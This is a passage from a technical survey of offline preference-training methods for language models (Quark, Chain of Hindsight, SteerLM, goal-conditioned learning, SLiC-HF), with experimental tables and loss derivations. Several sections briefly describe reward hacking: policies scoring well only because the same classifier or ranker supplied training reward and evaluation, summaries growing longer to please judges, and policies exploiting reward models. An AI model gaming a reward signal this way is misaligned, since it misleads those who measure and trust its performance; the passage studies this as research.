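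Quark generates new data during training, whereas the Decision Transformer learns from a fixed set of recordings. Quark also treats a whole response as one action with one score, so it has no running total to update. Its reward levels are quantiles, which makes the target relative. A user can ask for the top level without knowing what scores it contains, whereas a Decision Transformer user has to guess what return is achievable.

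### Experiments on GPT-2

In the main test, Lu and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters, on 85,000 prompts from a collection of prompts that tend to draw out toxic text. They then generated 25 continuations for each of 10,000 other prompts from the collection that were not themselves toxic. They recorded the highest toxicity score among the 25, averaged over prompts, and how often at least one continuation was toxic. They also used a larger GPT-2 model to compute perplexity, which is lower when that model assigns the text a higher probability. Lower values suggest more fluent writing. They repeated the test on creative-writing prompts not used in training.

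| | GPT-2 | PPO | Quark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average maximum toxicity | 0.527 | 0.218 | 0.196 |
| Prompts with a toxic continuation | 52.0% | 4.4% | 3.5% |
| Perplexity | 11.31 | 14.27 | 12.47 |
| Average maximum toxicity, writing prompts | 0.572 | 0.234 | 0.193 |
| Prompts with a toxic continuation, writing prompts | 61.0% | 4.8% | 1.8% |
| Perplexity, writing prompts | 12.99 | 15.49 | 14.49 |

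Both methods removed most of the measured toxicity, and Quark was slightly ahead of PPO in every row of the table. But Google's Perspective API, a toxicity classifier, supplied both the reward and the toxicity scores. A model that had only learned to avoid text the classifier flags would also score well.

Human ratings support the claim that Quark reduces toxicity, but they show it ahead of PPO on this measure only for the writing prompts. On the original type of prompt, raters judged Quark's text less toxic than GPT-2's in 21% of comparisons and more toxic in 7%. Quark and PPO tied there, at 12% each. On the writing prompts, Quark led PPO by 15% to 8%. Raters also found Quark's text more fluent than PPO's on both sets of prompts. Lu and colleagues ran the PPO baseline themselves and reported no error bars, citing limited compute.

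The sentiment experiments had a similar design, with a sentiment classifier used both to supply the reward and to measure the results. Given negative prompts, GPT-2 never produced a positive continuation, while PPO did so 43.1% of the time and Quark 46.6%. When the goal was to turn positive prompts negative, the share of positive continuations fell from 99.1% to 32.2% with PPO and 27.5% with Quark. Here raters did prefer Quark on the target itself, judging its text more positive than PPO's by 16% to 6% and more negative by 37% to 21%.

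To reduce repetition, Lu and colleagues trained the smallest GPT-2 with Quark, using eight quantiles and a reward for avoiding repeated word sequences. They compared Quark with unlikelihood training, a loss that directly lowers the probability of repeated tokens. On a five-point scale of overall quality, raters gave ordinary fine-tuning 1.96, Quark 2.77, unlikelihood training 3.00 and Quark combined with unlikelihood training 3.87. When a fault is easy to penalize token by token, a loss designed for it can work better than a reward for the whole response, and combining the two can work better still.

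### What each part contributes

Lu and colleagues then changed the sampling and the training data one at a time on the toxicity task and measured the results on validation prompts.

| Source of new responses | Quantiles used in training | Average maximum toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current model, top token | All | 0.194 | 12.72 |
| Current model, random token | All | 0.286 | 12.40 |
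| Original model | All | 0.291 | 12.53 |
| Current model, top token | Top only | 0.115 | 21.92 |
| Current model, no token | Top only | 0.263 | 14.19 |

If Quark samples only from the original model, it becomes close to an offline method, and the share of prompts with a toxic continuation rises from 3.5% to 18.3%. Much of Quark's success therefore depends on fresh samples. Asking for a random reward level during sampling is nearly as harmful, because fewer of the new responses are good.

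Training on the top quantile alone gives the lowest toxicity but makes the text less fluent and less varied. Perplexity nearly doubles, and the share of distinct word pairs falls from 0.79 to 0.43. Lu and colleagues suspect that the model overfits to a small set of responses. Including the worse responses therefore seems to help in practice, even though an ideal model would not need them. The last row is harder to explain. Dropping the top quantile's token more than doubles the toxicity, even though that token never varies when only the top quantile is in use and so carries no information about quality.

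The KL term had a smaller effect. Without it, toxicity was 0.192 and perplexity rose from 12.72 to 13.29. Estimating the term from the sampled token, as in PPO's penalty, instead of computing the exact sum over the vocabulary raised perplexity to 13.86, which was worse than using no penalty. More quantiles lowered toxicity but reduced fluency somewhat, as the three-response example would suggest.

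### Asking for a level that the data rarely contain

A label is only useful if the model has seen enough of what it stands for. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, examined this requirement for the Decision Transformer and similar methods. Suppose a user asks for a return of $f$ in an episode of $H$ steps. Let $\alpha$ be the smallest share of training episodes, from any starting point, that achieved $f$, and let $\varepsilon$ be the largest chance that an action has an unexpected result. If the program updates the target correctly, a perfectly trained model's average return falls short of $f$ by at most

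$$\varepsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2$$

With no randomness, $\varepsilon$ is zero, and given unlimited data, the model gets what the user asks for, however rare it was. With a finite dataset, the bound on the extra error also grows in proportion to $1/\alpha$, and $\alpha$ can shrink exponentially as episodes get longer.

Randomness is a problem because a reward label doesn't show whether a high reward came from a good choice or from luck. Adapting one of their examples, suppose one action always gives a reward of 0.9, while another gives 1 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise. Only the second can give 1, so a model asked for a reward of 1 always chooses it and averages 0.1. Text generation has little randomness of this kind, since adding a token always has the same result and a classifier gives the same text the same score. Noisy human ratings would bring the problem back, because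 a mediocre response that happened to get a generous rating would end up in the top quantile.

Quark partly avoids the problem of rare levels, since the top quantile always holds $1/K$ of the pool. But Quark sorts the responses to all prompts together, so a prompt that nearly always leads to toxic text may have no responses in the top quantile. The model's behaviour on that prompt then depends on what it has learned from other prompts. Repeated sampling under the top token gives such prompts more chances to produce a response that reaches the top quantile. If the model never writes a good response to any prompt, the top quantile contains only its least bad ones.

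In a simulation of a point moving on a plane, Brandfonbrener and colleagues showed how badly coverage can fail. The reward was +1 per step in the goal region and -1 per step in a ring around it, so random walks that reached the goal usually lost more than they gained. Return-conditioned models never learned to get a positive return, but a method based on dynamic programming did. Such methods value an action by the situation it leads to and can combine the good parts of different episodes, which return-conditioned learning in general can't do. Quark has a similar limitation. It gives every token the same low label in a response with a good opening and a toxic ending, whereas PPO's value network can assign different values to the two parts.

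### Several attributes at once

In *SteerLM*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023) extended conditioning from one score to several. They trained a model on human ratings to predict attributes such as quality, helpfulness, humour and toxicity on a scale from 0 to 9, and used it to label 348,600 conversations from Anthropic's helpful-harmless data. They then trained a language model to respond to a prompt given a list of attribute values. Finally, they generated responses from the language model with quality set to 9, used the attribute model to label them with the values they actually achieved, and trained the language model on them. This last step is roughly one round of Quark without the KL penalty.

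Labels made a large difference. GPT-4 scored a 43-billion-parameter model's answers to 80 prompts. Fine-tuning without labels reached 79.7% of ChatGPT-3.5's total, adding human attribute labels raised this to 96.2%, and the full procedure reached 104.2%. The resampling round contributed only 0.5 points, far less than fresh samples did for Quark. The final model's answers were also about 60% longer than ChatGPT's, and GPT-4 tends to favor longer answers. Twelve human judges also preferred the final model to ChatGPT, but the confidence intervals of the two models' ratings overlapped.

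The requested values were less reliable as controls. When Dong and colleagues raised the toxicity setting from 0 to 9 on 100 hostile conversations, the average Perspective score rose only from 0.063 to 0.104, possibly because few training responses were very toxic, though they did not test this. *HelpSteer2* (2024) acknowledges that the original SteerLM method does not explicitly make responses match the requested attributes. Its revised version samples several responses and adds a KL loss towards the distribution that Bayes' rule gives for those attributes. In a reimplementation for *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024), SteerLM also drifted far from the fine-tuned starting model and reached a very large perplexity, while DPO stayed close to it.

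Conditioning also leaves the unwanted behaviour in the model, where a different label can elicit it. Dong and colleagues suggest restricting which attributes users can set. Lu and colleagues propose deleting the embeddings of Quark's low-reward tokens before release, which they note would reduce the risk but not eliminate it.

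## How does Chain of Hindsight train on ranked responses and written feedback?

Chain of Hindsight is conditional training on a fixed dataset. Unlike Quark, which adds reward tokens, it labels responses with ordinary words and puts two responses to the same prompt into one training text. Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel introduced it in 2023 and reported that people preferred its summaries and dialogue to those of a model trained with PPO.

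### From a preference pair to one training text

Chain of Hindsight turns a question and its ranked answers into one continuous training text, which contains the question, then "Bad:" and the rejected answer, then "Good:" and the chosen answer. Longer templates replace these labels with phrases, such as "an unhelpful answer" and "a helpful answer".

A program produced the written feedback by filling in templates from existing ratings, and nobody commented on individual responses. The feedback therefore adds little information about a response beyond its rank. The wording may still help, because the model has already learned what "unhelpful" means during pretraining, whereas it would have to learn the meaning of a new reward token from scratch.

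Let $s$ be the whole text, $s_t$ its $t$-th token and $\mathcal{R}$ the positions that belong to responses. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t\in\mathcal{R}}\log\pi_\theta(s_t \mid s_{<t}) \;+\; \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pre}}(\theta)$$

Training covers both responses but not the feedback words, which the model only reads.

The second term, $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pre}}$, is the ordinary next-token loss on general pretraining text, weighted by $\lambda$. It is meant to stop the model from overfitting to a small feedback dataset and losing its general ability. Chain of Hindsight has no reference model or KL penalty, so this term is the main constraint keeping the policy near its starting point, though it does so only indirectly.

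Two answers to the same question often share names, facts and whole phrases, so when they appear side by side, the model can predict much of the second by copying from the first. To make copying less reliable, Chain of Hindsight hides a random 0% to 5% of the earlier tokens during training.

After training, the program adds "Good" after the user's prompt, and the model continues from there. The procedure needs no reward model. The training responses come from published datasets, and other models wrote most of them.

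### Where the hindsight comes from

The name Chain of Hindsight refers to hindsight experience replay, a 2017 algorithm for training agents to reach goals. If a robot tries to push a block to one spot but leaves it at another, the algorithm changes the goal to the spot where the block ended up. The robot can then learn from the failed attempt as an example of how to reach the new goal.

*The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) applied this idea to language models by treating the instruction as the goal. Its method samples answers from the model, checks whether each is correct, and rewrites the instruction to match the answer, so a wrong answer becomes a good example of following an instruction to answer wrongly. The method then fine-tunes the model on the rewritten pairs and samples again. This repeated sampling makes it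 closer to Quark than to Chain of Hindsight. Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel regard it as the special case of Chain of Hindsight in which each text contains only one response.

Any method of this kind can fail if the model learns to ignore the label. To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues added a contrastive term that raises an answer's probability under its own instruction relative to its probability under other examples' instructions. On 12 reasoning tasks with FLAN-T5-Large, their method scored 11.2% higher than PPO and 32.6% higher than fine-tuning on correct answers alone.

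### What the other response adds

A single label such as "bad" does not show what was wrong with a response. If the model is trained to predict a better summary after a bad one, it can lower its loss by learning how the two differ. The bad summary might, for example, leave out the main point or invent a detail. Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel hoped that models would learn to recognise and correct such faults this way.

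The other response also makes the label more precise, since "good" in a preference pair only means "better than the other one". The earlier example with responses A, B and C, whose rewards are 2, 1 and 0, shows how much this matters. Draw both members of each pair from the reference model and let the Bradley-Terry model choose between them. The probability that $y$ is the chosen response is then

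$$p(y \mid x, \text{good}) = 2\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\sum_{z}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z \mid x)\,\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,z)\big)$$

where $z$ runs over the possible rivals. If the rival is already in the text, the sum reduces to a single term, and the probabilities need rescaling to add up to one. A model that fits such data perfectly would respond as follows, provided that some training texts put the good response first, so that it has seen "Good" directly after a prompt.

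| Text after the prompt | A | B | C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 0.200 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.90 |
| "Good" | 0.292 | 0.523 | 0.185 | 1.11 |
| "Bad", then C, then "Good" | 0.255 | 0.528 | 0.217 | 1.04 |
| "Bad", then A, then "Good" | 0.370 | 0.498 | 0.132 | 1.24 |

If the prompt labels the best response "Bad", the model's next response improves because it has to be better than a strong response. Labeling the worst response "Bad" means the next one only has to be better than a weak response, and the result is worse than with "Good" alone. But users prompt with "Good" alone, which doesn't specify a response to improve on, so the model averages over all the responses that its answer might have been ranked above.

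That average equals the distribution of chosen responses, so plain fine-tuning on the chosen half of each pair would give the same policy. This policy scores 1.06 on the KL-penalised objective with $\beta = 1$, compared with 1.14 for the RLHF target. It also scores less than best-of-two filtering, which gets 1.11, because a Bradley-Terry labeller sometimes picks the worse response.

If a real model trained with Chain of Hindsight does better than one fine-tuned on chosen responses, the gain must come from generalisation, meaning that the network learned something from comparing responses that it applies to new prompts. Experiments are needed to show whether this happens.

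### The 2023 experiments

Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel ran their main comparisons on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and also used OPT, Meta's family of open models. They trained on three datasets together: the TL;DR summary comparisons, Anthropic's helpful-harmless dialogues, and comparisons of answers from WebGPT, an OpenAI model that looks up information online. They hired 75 people to compare outputs.

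| Task | Preferred Chain of Hindsight | Preferred RLHF | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 45.3% | 30.8% | 23.9% |
| Dialogue | 36.9% | 23.4% | 39.7% |

Excluding ties, Chain of Hindsight won about 60% of the comparisons on both tasks. It also beat single-label conditional training, by about 13 percentage points on summaries. This second result is a better test of the method's central idea, because both models learned from labelled good and bad responses. It suggests that seeing good and bad responses together helps the network generalise. The longer feedback phrases contributed less, since replacing them with bare labels lowered performance only slightly.

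The smallest models did slightly worse with Chain of Hindsight than with plain fine-tuning, but the method did better than fine-tuning as model size increased. That fits the idea that its gains come from generalisation, since a small model may not be able to identify how two paragraphs differ.

The comparison with PPO calls for caution because Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel trained the PPO baseline themselves, and PPO's results depend heavily on tuning. Their automatic dialogue test also measured only how well a model could classify which of two existing replies people had preferred, and a model can be good at that without writing good replies. The human comparisons are therefore the better evidence, at least for dialogue.

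An outside test was much less favourable. Song, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment*, trained LLaMA-7B on the helpful-harmless data and scored its replies with a reward model not used in training. Chain of Hindsight scored 45.0, compared with 48.8 for plain fine-tuning and 38.9 for the untrained model. On the harmlessness prompts it scored 45.5, below the untrained model's 51.2. This may be because the method also trains on the harmful replies, and the 7-billion-parameter model did not associate them only with the label "bad".

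However, its replies had the highest BLEU score of any model trained on that data. BLEU measures word overlap with a reference reply, so the model had learned to imitate the dataset's wording without favoring its better content. Song and colleagues were also presenting a rival method, and their RLHF baseline barely beat plain fine-tuning, so they may not have tuned every baseline well. Still, the two studies' results conflict on whether Chain of Hindsight beats plain fine-tuning at about the same model size, so it would be unwise to rely on the 2023 win rates alone.

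### Training on actual critiques

Templates don't show what a model could learn from comments on a particular response. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shift in how researchers use such comments. Early studies had a model revise its answer in response to a critique, then trained only on the revised answer. Later work keeps the critique in the training text so the model can learn how feedback and responses relate.

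In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on mathematics problems. The model wrote eight answers to each problem, and GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, critiqued one correct and one incorrect answer. The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to produce each of these two answers when given its critique. The Bayes' rule account of labels also applies to critiques, so an ideal model asked for "correct and clear" favours answers that would probably earn that comment.

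The model learned to match the quality of its answers to the critique in the prompt. On the MATH500 benchmark, it solved 68.5% of problems with a positive critique in the prompt and 17.1% with a damning one, compared with 63.8% before training. Training on wrong answers therefore did not reduce its accuracy when it was prompted for good ones.

But on fixed data, training with critiques raised average accuracy across five mathematics benchmarks only from 27.0% to 28.8%, while fine-tuning on correct answers alone raised it to 30.4%. Accuracy reached 38.7% when Luo and colleagues added rounds of sampling, in which the model answered while conditioned on a positive critique and GPT-5-nano wrote a new critique of each answer. This was about the same as the 38.4% achieved with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores each answer relative to others for the same problem. Quark's results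 also depended on fresh samples.

The quality of the critiques had only a modest effect. In a separate set of runs, casual user-style comments gave 32.8%, compared with 35.3% for detailed reviews. Praise for brevity was a bigger problem. When the requested critiques mentioned concision, the model wrote shorter answers, received more praise for being concise, and learned to write even shorter ones. The researchers had to remove critiques about length to keep training stable.

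### Goals stated as thresholds

In *Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) returned to numerical scores but wrote the labels as instructions. A typical label specifies "a non-toxicity score greater than 0.80" and gives the range of scores as 0 to 1.

The method sorts a fixed set of scored responses into five equal groups, as Quark does, but treats each group's lower boundary as a threshold to exceed. A response in the top group therefore also serves as an example for every lower threshold. The method discards thresholds below the median because nobody will ask for a poor response when using the model. Without this step, average maximum toxicity rose from 0.115 to 0.156.

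The experiments used Qwen3-4B-Instruct. For toxicity, the model wrote one response to each of 85,000 prompts before training, and Perspective API scored the responses. For code, the training data were existing Python solutions, scored by their speed relative to other solutions to the same problem. Programs that failed their tests scored zero. The toxicity figures in the table are the highest score among five responses to each prompt, averaged over prompts.

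| Method | Training responses | Toxicity | Code that passed | Code speed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the best quarter | Fixed | 0.139 | 72.3% | 0.563 |
| Tokens for score groups | Fixed | 0.134 | 71.8% | 0.650 |
| Tokens for thresholds | Fixed | 0.125 | 76.4% | 0.676 |
| Thresholds in words | Fixed | 0.115 | 77.7% | 0.714 |
| Quark | Sampled during training | 0.107 | 81.3% | 0.730 |
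| PPO | Sampled during training | 0.102 | 82.6% | 0.719 |

Stating goals as thresholds and putting them into words both helped. The method also beat the other offline baselines, including DPO, which reached a 67.5% pass rate and a speed score of 0.498 on code. DPO trained on the pairs with the largest differences in running time, which may have taught the model speed at the expense of correctness. The threshold method also beat the offline alternatives at recommending products from Amazon reviews.

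Quark and PPO still performed better than the threshold method, most clearly in the share of programs that passed. They also took longer. On code, Quark needed 20.8 hours and PPO 24.5, compared with 12.4 for the threshold method. As in the original Quark experiments, the same toxicity classifier produced both the training scores and the final measurements.

Most of the improvement came from stating the goals rather than from repeating good responses under several thresholds. When Li and colleagues repeated the same responses the same number of times without stating any goal, toxicity was 0.132 and 72.7% of programs passed, only slightly better than ordinary fine-tuning.

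Yet the responses that train the highest threshold are the same ones that make up the top score group. Li and colleagues prove that a close fit to them leads back to their average quality. For goal $g$, let $\bar r_g$ be the average score of the training responses, $J_g$ the average score of the model's own responses to the same prompts, and $\epsilon_g$ the average KL divergence from the data's distribution to the model's. Then

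$$|J_g - \bar r_g| \;\le\; (r_{\max}-r_{\min})\sqrt{\epsilon_g/2}$$

where $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest possible scores. With scores between 0 and 1 and a divergence of 0.02, the model's average can differ from the data's by at most 0.1. This is the same limit that the A, B, C example showed for Chain of Hindsight, and it holds for thresholds as well as for score groups.

The bound covers only the training prompts, so the model may still generalise better to new ones, and Li and colleagues say their gains come from this. They tested the limits of this generalisation by asking for scores above any threshold used in training. Setting the goal slightly higher improved the results a little, but performance declined as they raised it towards 1.24 times the highest training threshold.

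## How does SLiC-HF train on a likelihood margin?

SLiC-HF is a contrastive method that raises the likelihood of the chosen response in a preference pair relative to the rejected one until the difference reaches a set margin. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues at Google (2023) introduced it in *SLiC-HF* and tested it on TL;DR summaries.

### The loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \max\big(0,\; \delta - \log\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) + \log\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)\big) \;-\; \lambda\,\log\pi_\theta(y_{\mathrm{tgt}} \mid x)$$

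The first term is a hinge loss that decreases linearly as the gap between the two log-probabilities widens and stays at zero once the gap reaches the margin $\delta$, which Zhao, Joshi and colleagues set to 1. (They sometimes call the margin $\beta$, but it is not the KL coefficient.) The second term is ordinary fine-tuning on a target response $y_{\mathrm{tgt}}$, such as the human-written summary, weighted by $\lambda$.

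In the running example, A is the better response, but the reference model gives it a probability of 0.2 and gives B 0.5. Their log-probabilities are −1.61 and −0.69, so the hinge loss starts at 1 + 1.61 − 0.69 = 1.92. It reaches zero when A is $e \approx 2.7$ times as probable as B. This factor is the same for every pair, whatever the reference model's probabilities or the difference in reward.

| Pair | Ratio in the reference model | Starting loss | Ratio where the loss reaches zero | Ratio in the RLHF target ($\beta = 1$) |
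|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.40 | 1.92 | 2.72 | 1.09 |
| B over C | 1.67 | 0.49 | 2.72 | 4.53 |
| A over C | 0.67 | 1.41 | 2.72 | 4.93 |

Compared with the RLHF target, SLiC-HF pushes A too far above B and stops too early on the other two pairs. No single value of $\beta$ would make the two match on all three pairs. The policy that only just meets all three margins has probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 and scores 1.06 on the KL-penalised objective, against 1.14 for the target. A policy that answers A 99% of the time can also have a hinge loss of zero, but it scores only about 0.45. Training tends to end near the first policy because the gradient becomes zero once the margins are met.

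The choice of pairs matters too. If the model has one adjustable score per response and is trained only to prefer A over B, it ends with probabilities of 0.51 for A, 0.19 for B and 0.30 for C. B has fallen below C, even though C is the worse response, and only a pair that contrasts B with C would correct this.

The fine-tuning term replaces the KL penalty. It helps keep the policy close to the fine-tuned model without a second copy of the weights, but its effect seems small. *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), from the same group, varied the term's weight $\lambda$ from 0 to 500. The share of summaries that an outside language model preferred to the human-written ones stayed between 67.3% and 67.8%. The hinge's cut-off, a low learning rate and the choice of when to stop training probably do more to limit how far the policy moves.

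### From similarity to preference

SLiC-HF applies an earlier loss, sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC), to human feedback. Zhao, Khalman and colleagues (2022) developed SLiC in *Calibrating Sequence likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation* because the probabilities that fine-tuned models assign to their outputs are a poor guide to quality. Searching more widely for a highly probable output often makes the text worse. Most datasets give one target text per input, so the model never learns how to rank several plausible ones.

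SLiC had the fine-tuned model write several candidates for each training input, then ranked them by similarity to the human-written text. The similarity score compared the model's internal representations of short runs of tokens, so SLiC needed no outside judge. Training then made the more similar candidate of each pair more probable.

Zhao, Khalman and colleagues compared four losses on a summarisation model with 500 million parameters. The fixed-margin hinge raised the average ROUGE score, a measure of word overlap with the human text, by 4.3%. A hinge whose margin grew with the difference in similarity raised it by 3.6%, and maximising expected similarity raised it by 3.5%. They concluded that the order of the candidates matters more than the size of the differences between them, which gives some support for a fixed margin, at least when the scores are rough. Without any regularising term,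 the model kept about 85% of the gain, and a KL penalty worked about as well as the fine-tuning term.

After calibration, searching through more candidates kept improving the output. But training for similarity to a human text limits output quality just as imitation does. SLiC-HF therefore keeps the loss but replaces similarity with human preference.

### Two sources of pairs

The direct form of SLiC-HF trains on existing human comparisons. For TL;DR, Stiennon and colleagues collected these comparisons, and other models wrote most of the summaries being compared. This form needs no reward model or sampling, and is almost as simple to run as fine-tuning.

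The other form, sample-rank, makes new pairs from the model's own output:

1. A judge model learns from the human comparisons to predict which of two summaries people would prefer.
2. The frozen fine-tuned model writes eight summaries of each post in the fine-tuning data.
3. The judge ranks the eight in a knockout tournament. Four matches leave four winners, two more leave two, and a final leaves one.
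4. Each of the seven matches gives a winner and a loser, which become the chosen and rejected responses for the hinge loss.

All the sampling and judging happens before training starts. The responses are on-policy only at the first step.

*RewardAnything* (2025) points out that comparing ten responses in every possible pairing takes 45 judgements, whereas a tournament takes nine. Strong responses also appear in more of the tournament's pairs, because only winners advance to later rounds. Liu and colleagues tested whether the later rounds help, using DPO's loss in place of the hinge. With eight samples per post, training on the full tournament instead of first-round pairs alone raised the win rate from 88.6% to 90.7% as measured by the training judge, but only from 68.5% to 68.6% as measured by the outside model.

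### Ranking model or reward model

Zhao, Joshi and colleagues tried two types of model for judging summaries, both with 11 billion parameters. The ranking model takes a post with two summaries and outputs "A" or "B". The reward model takes a post with one summary and outputs "Good" or "Bad", and the probability of "Good" is the score. On held-out human comparisons, the ranking model matched the human choice 73.2% of the time and the reward model 71.3%.

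The SLiC-HF paper argues that people judge summaries more reliably when they compare two at a time, and that turning these comparisons into separate scores adds noise. SLiC-HF only needs to know which of two responses is better, so it can use the ranking model as it is, whereas PPO needs a score for each response.

However, SLiC-HF's reward model learned from each summary separately, so a mediocre summary counted as "Good" if its rival was worse. The usual Bradley-Terry reward model avoids this problem because it learns from the difference between two scores. The two-point gap may therefore overstate the advantage of ranking models.

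Later evidence on pairwise training is mixed. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) cites studies in which training on pairs beat training on individual scores for mathematical reasoning and for ranking speech by quality, and another on Atari games in which neither was consistently better. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes training conversational characters for a live product, used individual scores for reinforcement learning. For evaluation, it used both judges that score responses individually and judges that compare pairs, partly to catch policies that exploit the reward model.

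### Results on TL;DR

The policy in the main experiments was T5-large, which has 770 million parameters. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which the ranking model preferred a trained model's summary to the human-written one.

| Training | Average words | Ranker win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on human-written summaries | 23.6 | 45.0% |
| Further fine-tuning on chosen summaries from the human pairs | 31.2 | 51.7% |
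| Further fine-tuning on the best of eight samples | 28.3 | 65.4% |
| SLiC-HF, direct | 41.0 | 82.9% |
| SLiC-HF, sample-rank with the reward model | 38.4 | 82.4% |
| SLiC-HF, sample-rank with the ranking model | 38.0 | 86.2% |

Best-of-eight fine-tuning and SLiC-HF (the last row) used the same ranking model and the same number of samples. The main difference is that SLiC-HF also trains on the lower-ranked samples, which suggests that explicit negative examples account for much of the 21-point gain. Length may be a confounder, since SLiC-HF's summaries were a third longer.

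A human evaluation supports the ranking. Raters saw four summaries of each of 100 posts and chose the sample-rank model's summary 73% of the time, the human-written one 13%, and each of the two fine-tuned models' summaries 5%. The sample-rank model also had the highest average quality among summaries of similar length. Its summaries were free of factual errors 96.6% of the time, compared with about 94% to 95% for the others.

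Raising the number of samples per post from eight to 64 increased the win rate only from 86.2% to 86.4%, while using an 11-billion-parameter policy increased it to 96.1%. Fine-tuning on the best sample instead of the human-written summary gave 85.5%, so the method can work on prompts that have no human-written answer.

### The comparison with PPO

Zhao, Joshi and colleagues asked human raters to compare SLiC-HF's summaries with those Stiennon and colleagues had released from their 6.7-billion-parameter PPO model. They did not train a PPO model themselves. Raters preferred the 770-million-parameter SLiC-HF model by 66% to 34% when it was trained with the ranking model, and by 56% to 44% when it was trained with the reward model. The second difference was not statistically significant.

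SLiC-HF's summaries averaged 37 to 38 words, and PPO's averaged 33. Among summaries of similar length, the two methods did about equally well, so the result is stronger evidence that SLiC-HF matches PPO on this task than that it beats PPO.

Borrowing the PPO outputs ruled out bad tuning of the baseline by the SLiC-HF team, but it also meant that the two systems differed in much more than the training algorithm. They started from different pretrained models with different architectures, and SLiC-HF's judge was larger than PPO's 6.7-billion-parameter reward model, though about equally accurate. The fine-tuned models that each method set out to improve were at least similar in quality, since raters preferred SLiC-HF's T5 model to Stiennon and colleagues' model by 56% to 44%, again not a significant difference. A controlled test became easier once *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*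 (2024) had reproduced the original PPO work on openly available models.

### Other judges

The ranker win rates warrant more caution than the human results because the ranking model that labelled the sample-rank pairs also scored the policy trained on them. Quark's toxicity scores have the same weakness.

The direct form also depended on the ranking model. During training, the loss fell as expected, but the summaries never stopped getting longer. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues suspect that training on text from other models caused this. The researchers used the ranking model to pick the checkpoint behind the 82.9% figure, so anyone training the direct form without such a model would need another way to decide when to stop.

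The hinge loss may add to the problem, since it compares the probabilities of whole responses and each extra token lowers them. If tokens have a typical probability of 0.5, a chosen summary ten tokens longer than the rejected one starts with a log-probability 6.9 lower, and training must close that gap before the pair stops affecting the model.

Liu and colleagues tested both forms with more judges. One was a separate reward model trained on the same human comparisons, and the other was PaLM 2-L, a large Google language model that judged from a few worked examples and was not used in training. The figures are win rates against the human-written summary or, for the helpfulness part of Anthropic's dialogue data, against the reply that human raters preferred.

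| Task and form | Training ranker | Separate reward model | PaLM 2-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, direct | 86.9% | 79.8% | 60.5% |
| Summaries, sample-rank | 90.2% | 80.2% | 67.3% |
| Dialogue, direct | 36.0% | 27.6% | 15.7% |
| Dialogue, sample-rank | 80.8% | 54.6% | 30.7% |

On summaries, the two forms scored almost equally with the judges trained on the comparison data, but seven points apart with PaLM 2-L. Liu and colleagues call this reward hacking, since the hinge loss scored better than other losses with the ranker but worse with PaLM 2-L. On dialogue, the direct form failed by every measure.

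These runs dropped SLiC-HF's fine-tuning term and tournament, and their settings imply a margin of 20, where the original used 1. With a margin that large, training keeps widening the gap between the two responses until the chosen one is about 500 million times as probable as the rejected one, which would make over-optimisation more likely.

Human raters did not fully agree with the automatic judges. In a three-way test of a modified hinge loss, they picked the direct model's summary 21% of the time and the sample-rank model's 11%, with most of the remaining votes going to a third variant. On dialogue, they picked the direct model 13% of the time and the sample-rank model 22%. Sample-rank's advantage therefore seems clear for dialogue but uncertain for summaries.

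### Memory and parallel work

Zhao, Joshi and colleagues also compared the resources SLiC-HF needs with those that Stiennon and colleagues' PPO setup needs. In the table, $p$ is the number of parameters in the policy.

| | PPO | SLiC-HF, sample-rank | SLiC-HF, direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other models needed | Reward, value, reference | Ranking | None |
| Responses generated | 1 million | 800,000 | None |
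| Weights in memory during training | $4p$ | $p$ | $p$ |
| Parameters updated per step | $2p$ | $p$ | $p$ |
| Responses generated in parallel | One batch | Whole training set | None |

SLiC-HF and PPO use a similar number of samples, so most of the saving comes from when the sampling happens. PPO updates the policy after every batch, here 512 responses, and can't generate the next batch until the update finishes. SLiC-HF samples everything from one frozen model before training, so any number of machines can share the work. They can also process each post once and reuse the result for all eight summaries. A training step then takes about as long as a fine-tuning step.

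The factor of four applies to model weights during training, and only when all four PPO networks are the same size. It excludes the computation the ranking model does before training. In these experiments the ranking model had 14 times as many parameters as the policy, and seven comparisons for each of 117,000 posts makes about 820,000 in total. Smaller ranking models did not train reliably. The table also counts parameters and samples, not hours, so it doesn't show how much faster the whole procedure was.

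Doing without a reference model saves less when the training responses are fixed, because a program can then compute the reference model's probabilities once, store them and unload the model. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation for a widely used training library, lists this as an option.

SLiC-HF also has no value network. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues see this as an advantage, because half-finished summaries are hard even for people to judge, and errors in a value network's estimates add noise to PPO. The drawback, as with Quark, is that the loss can't identify which parts of a response are good or bad.

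### Later versions of the hinge

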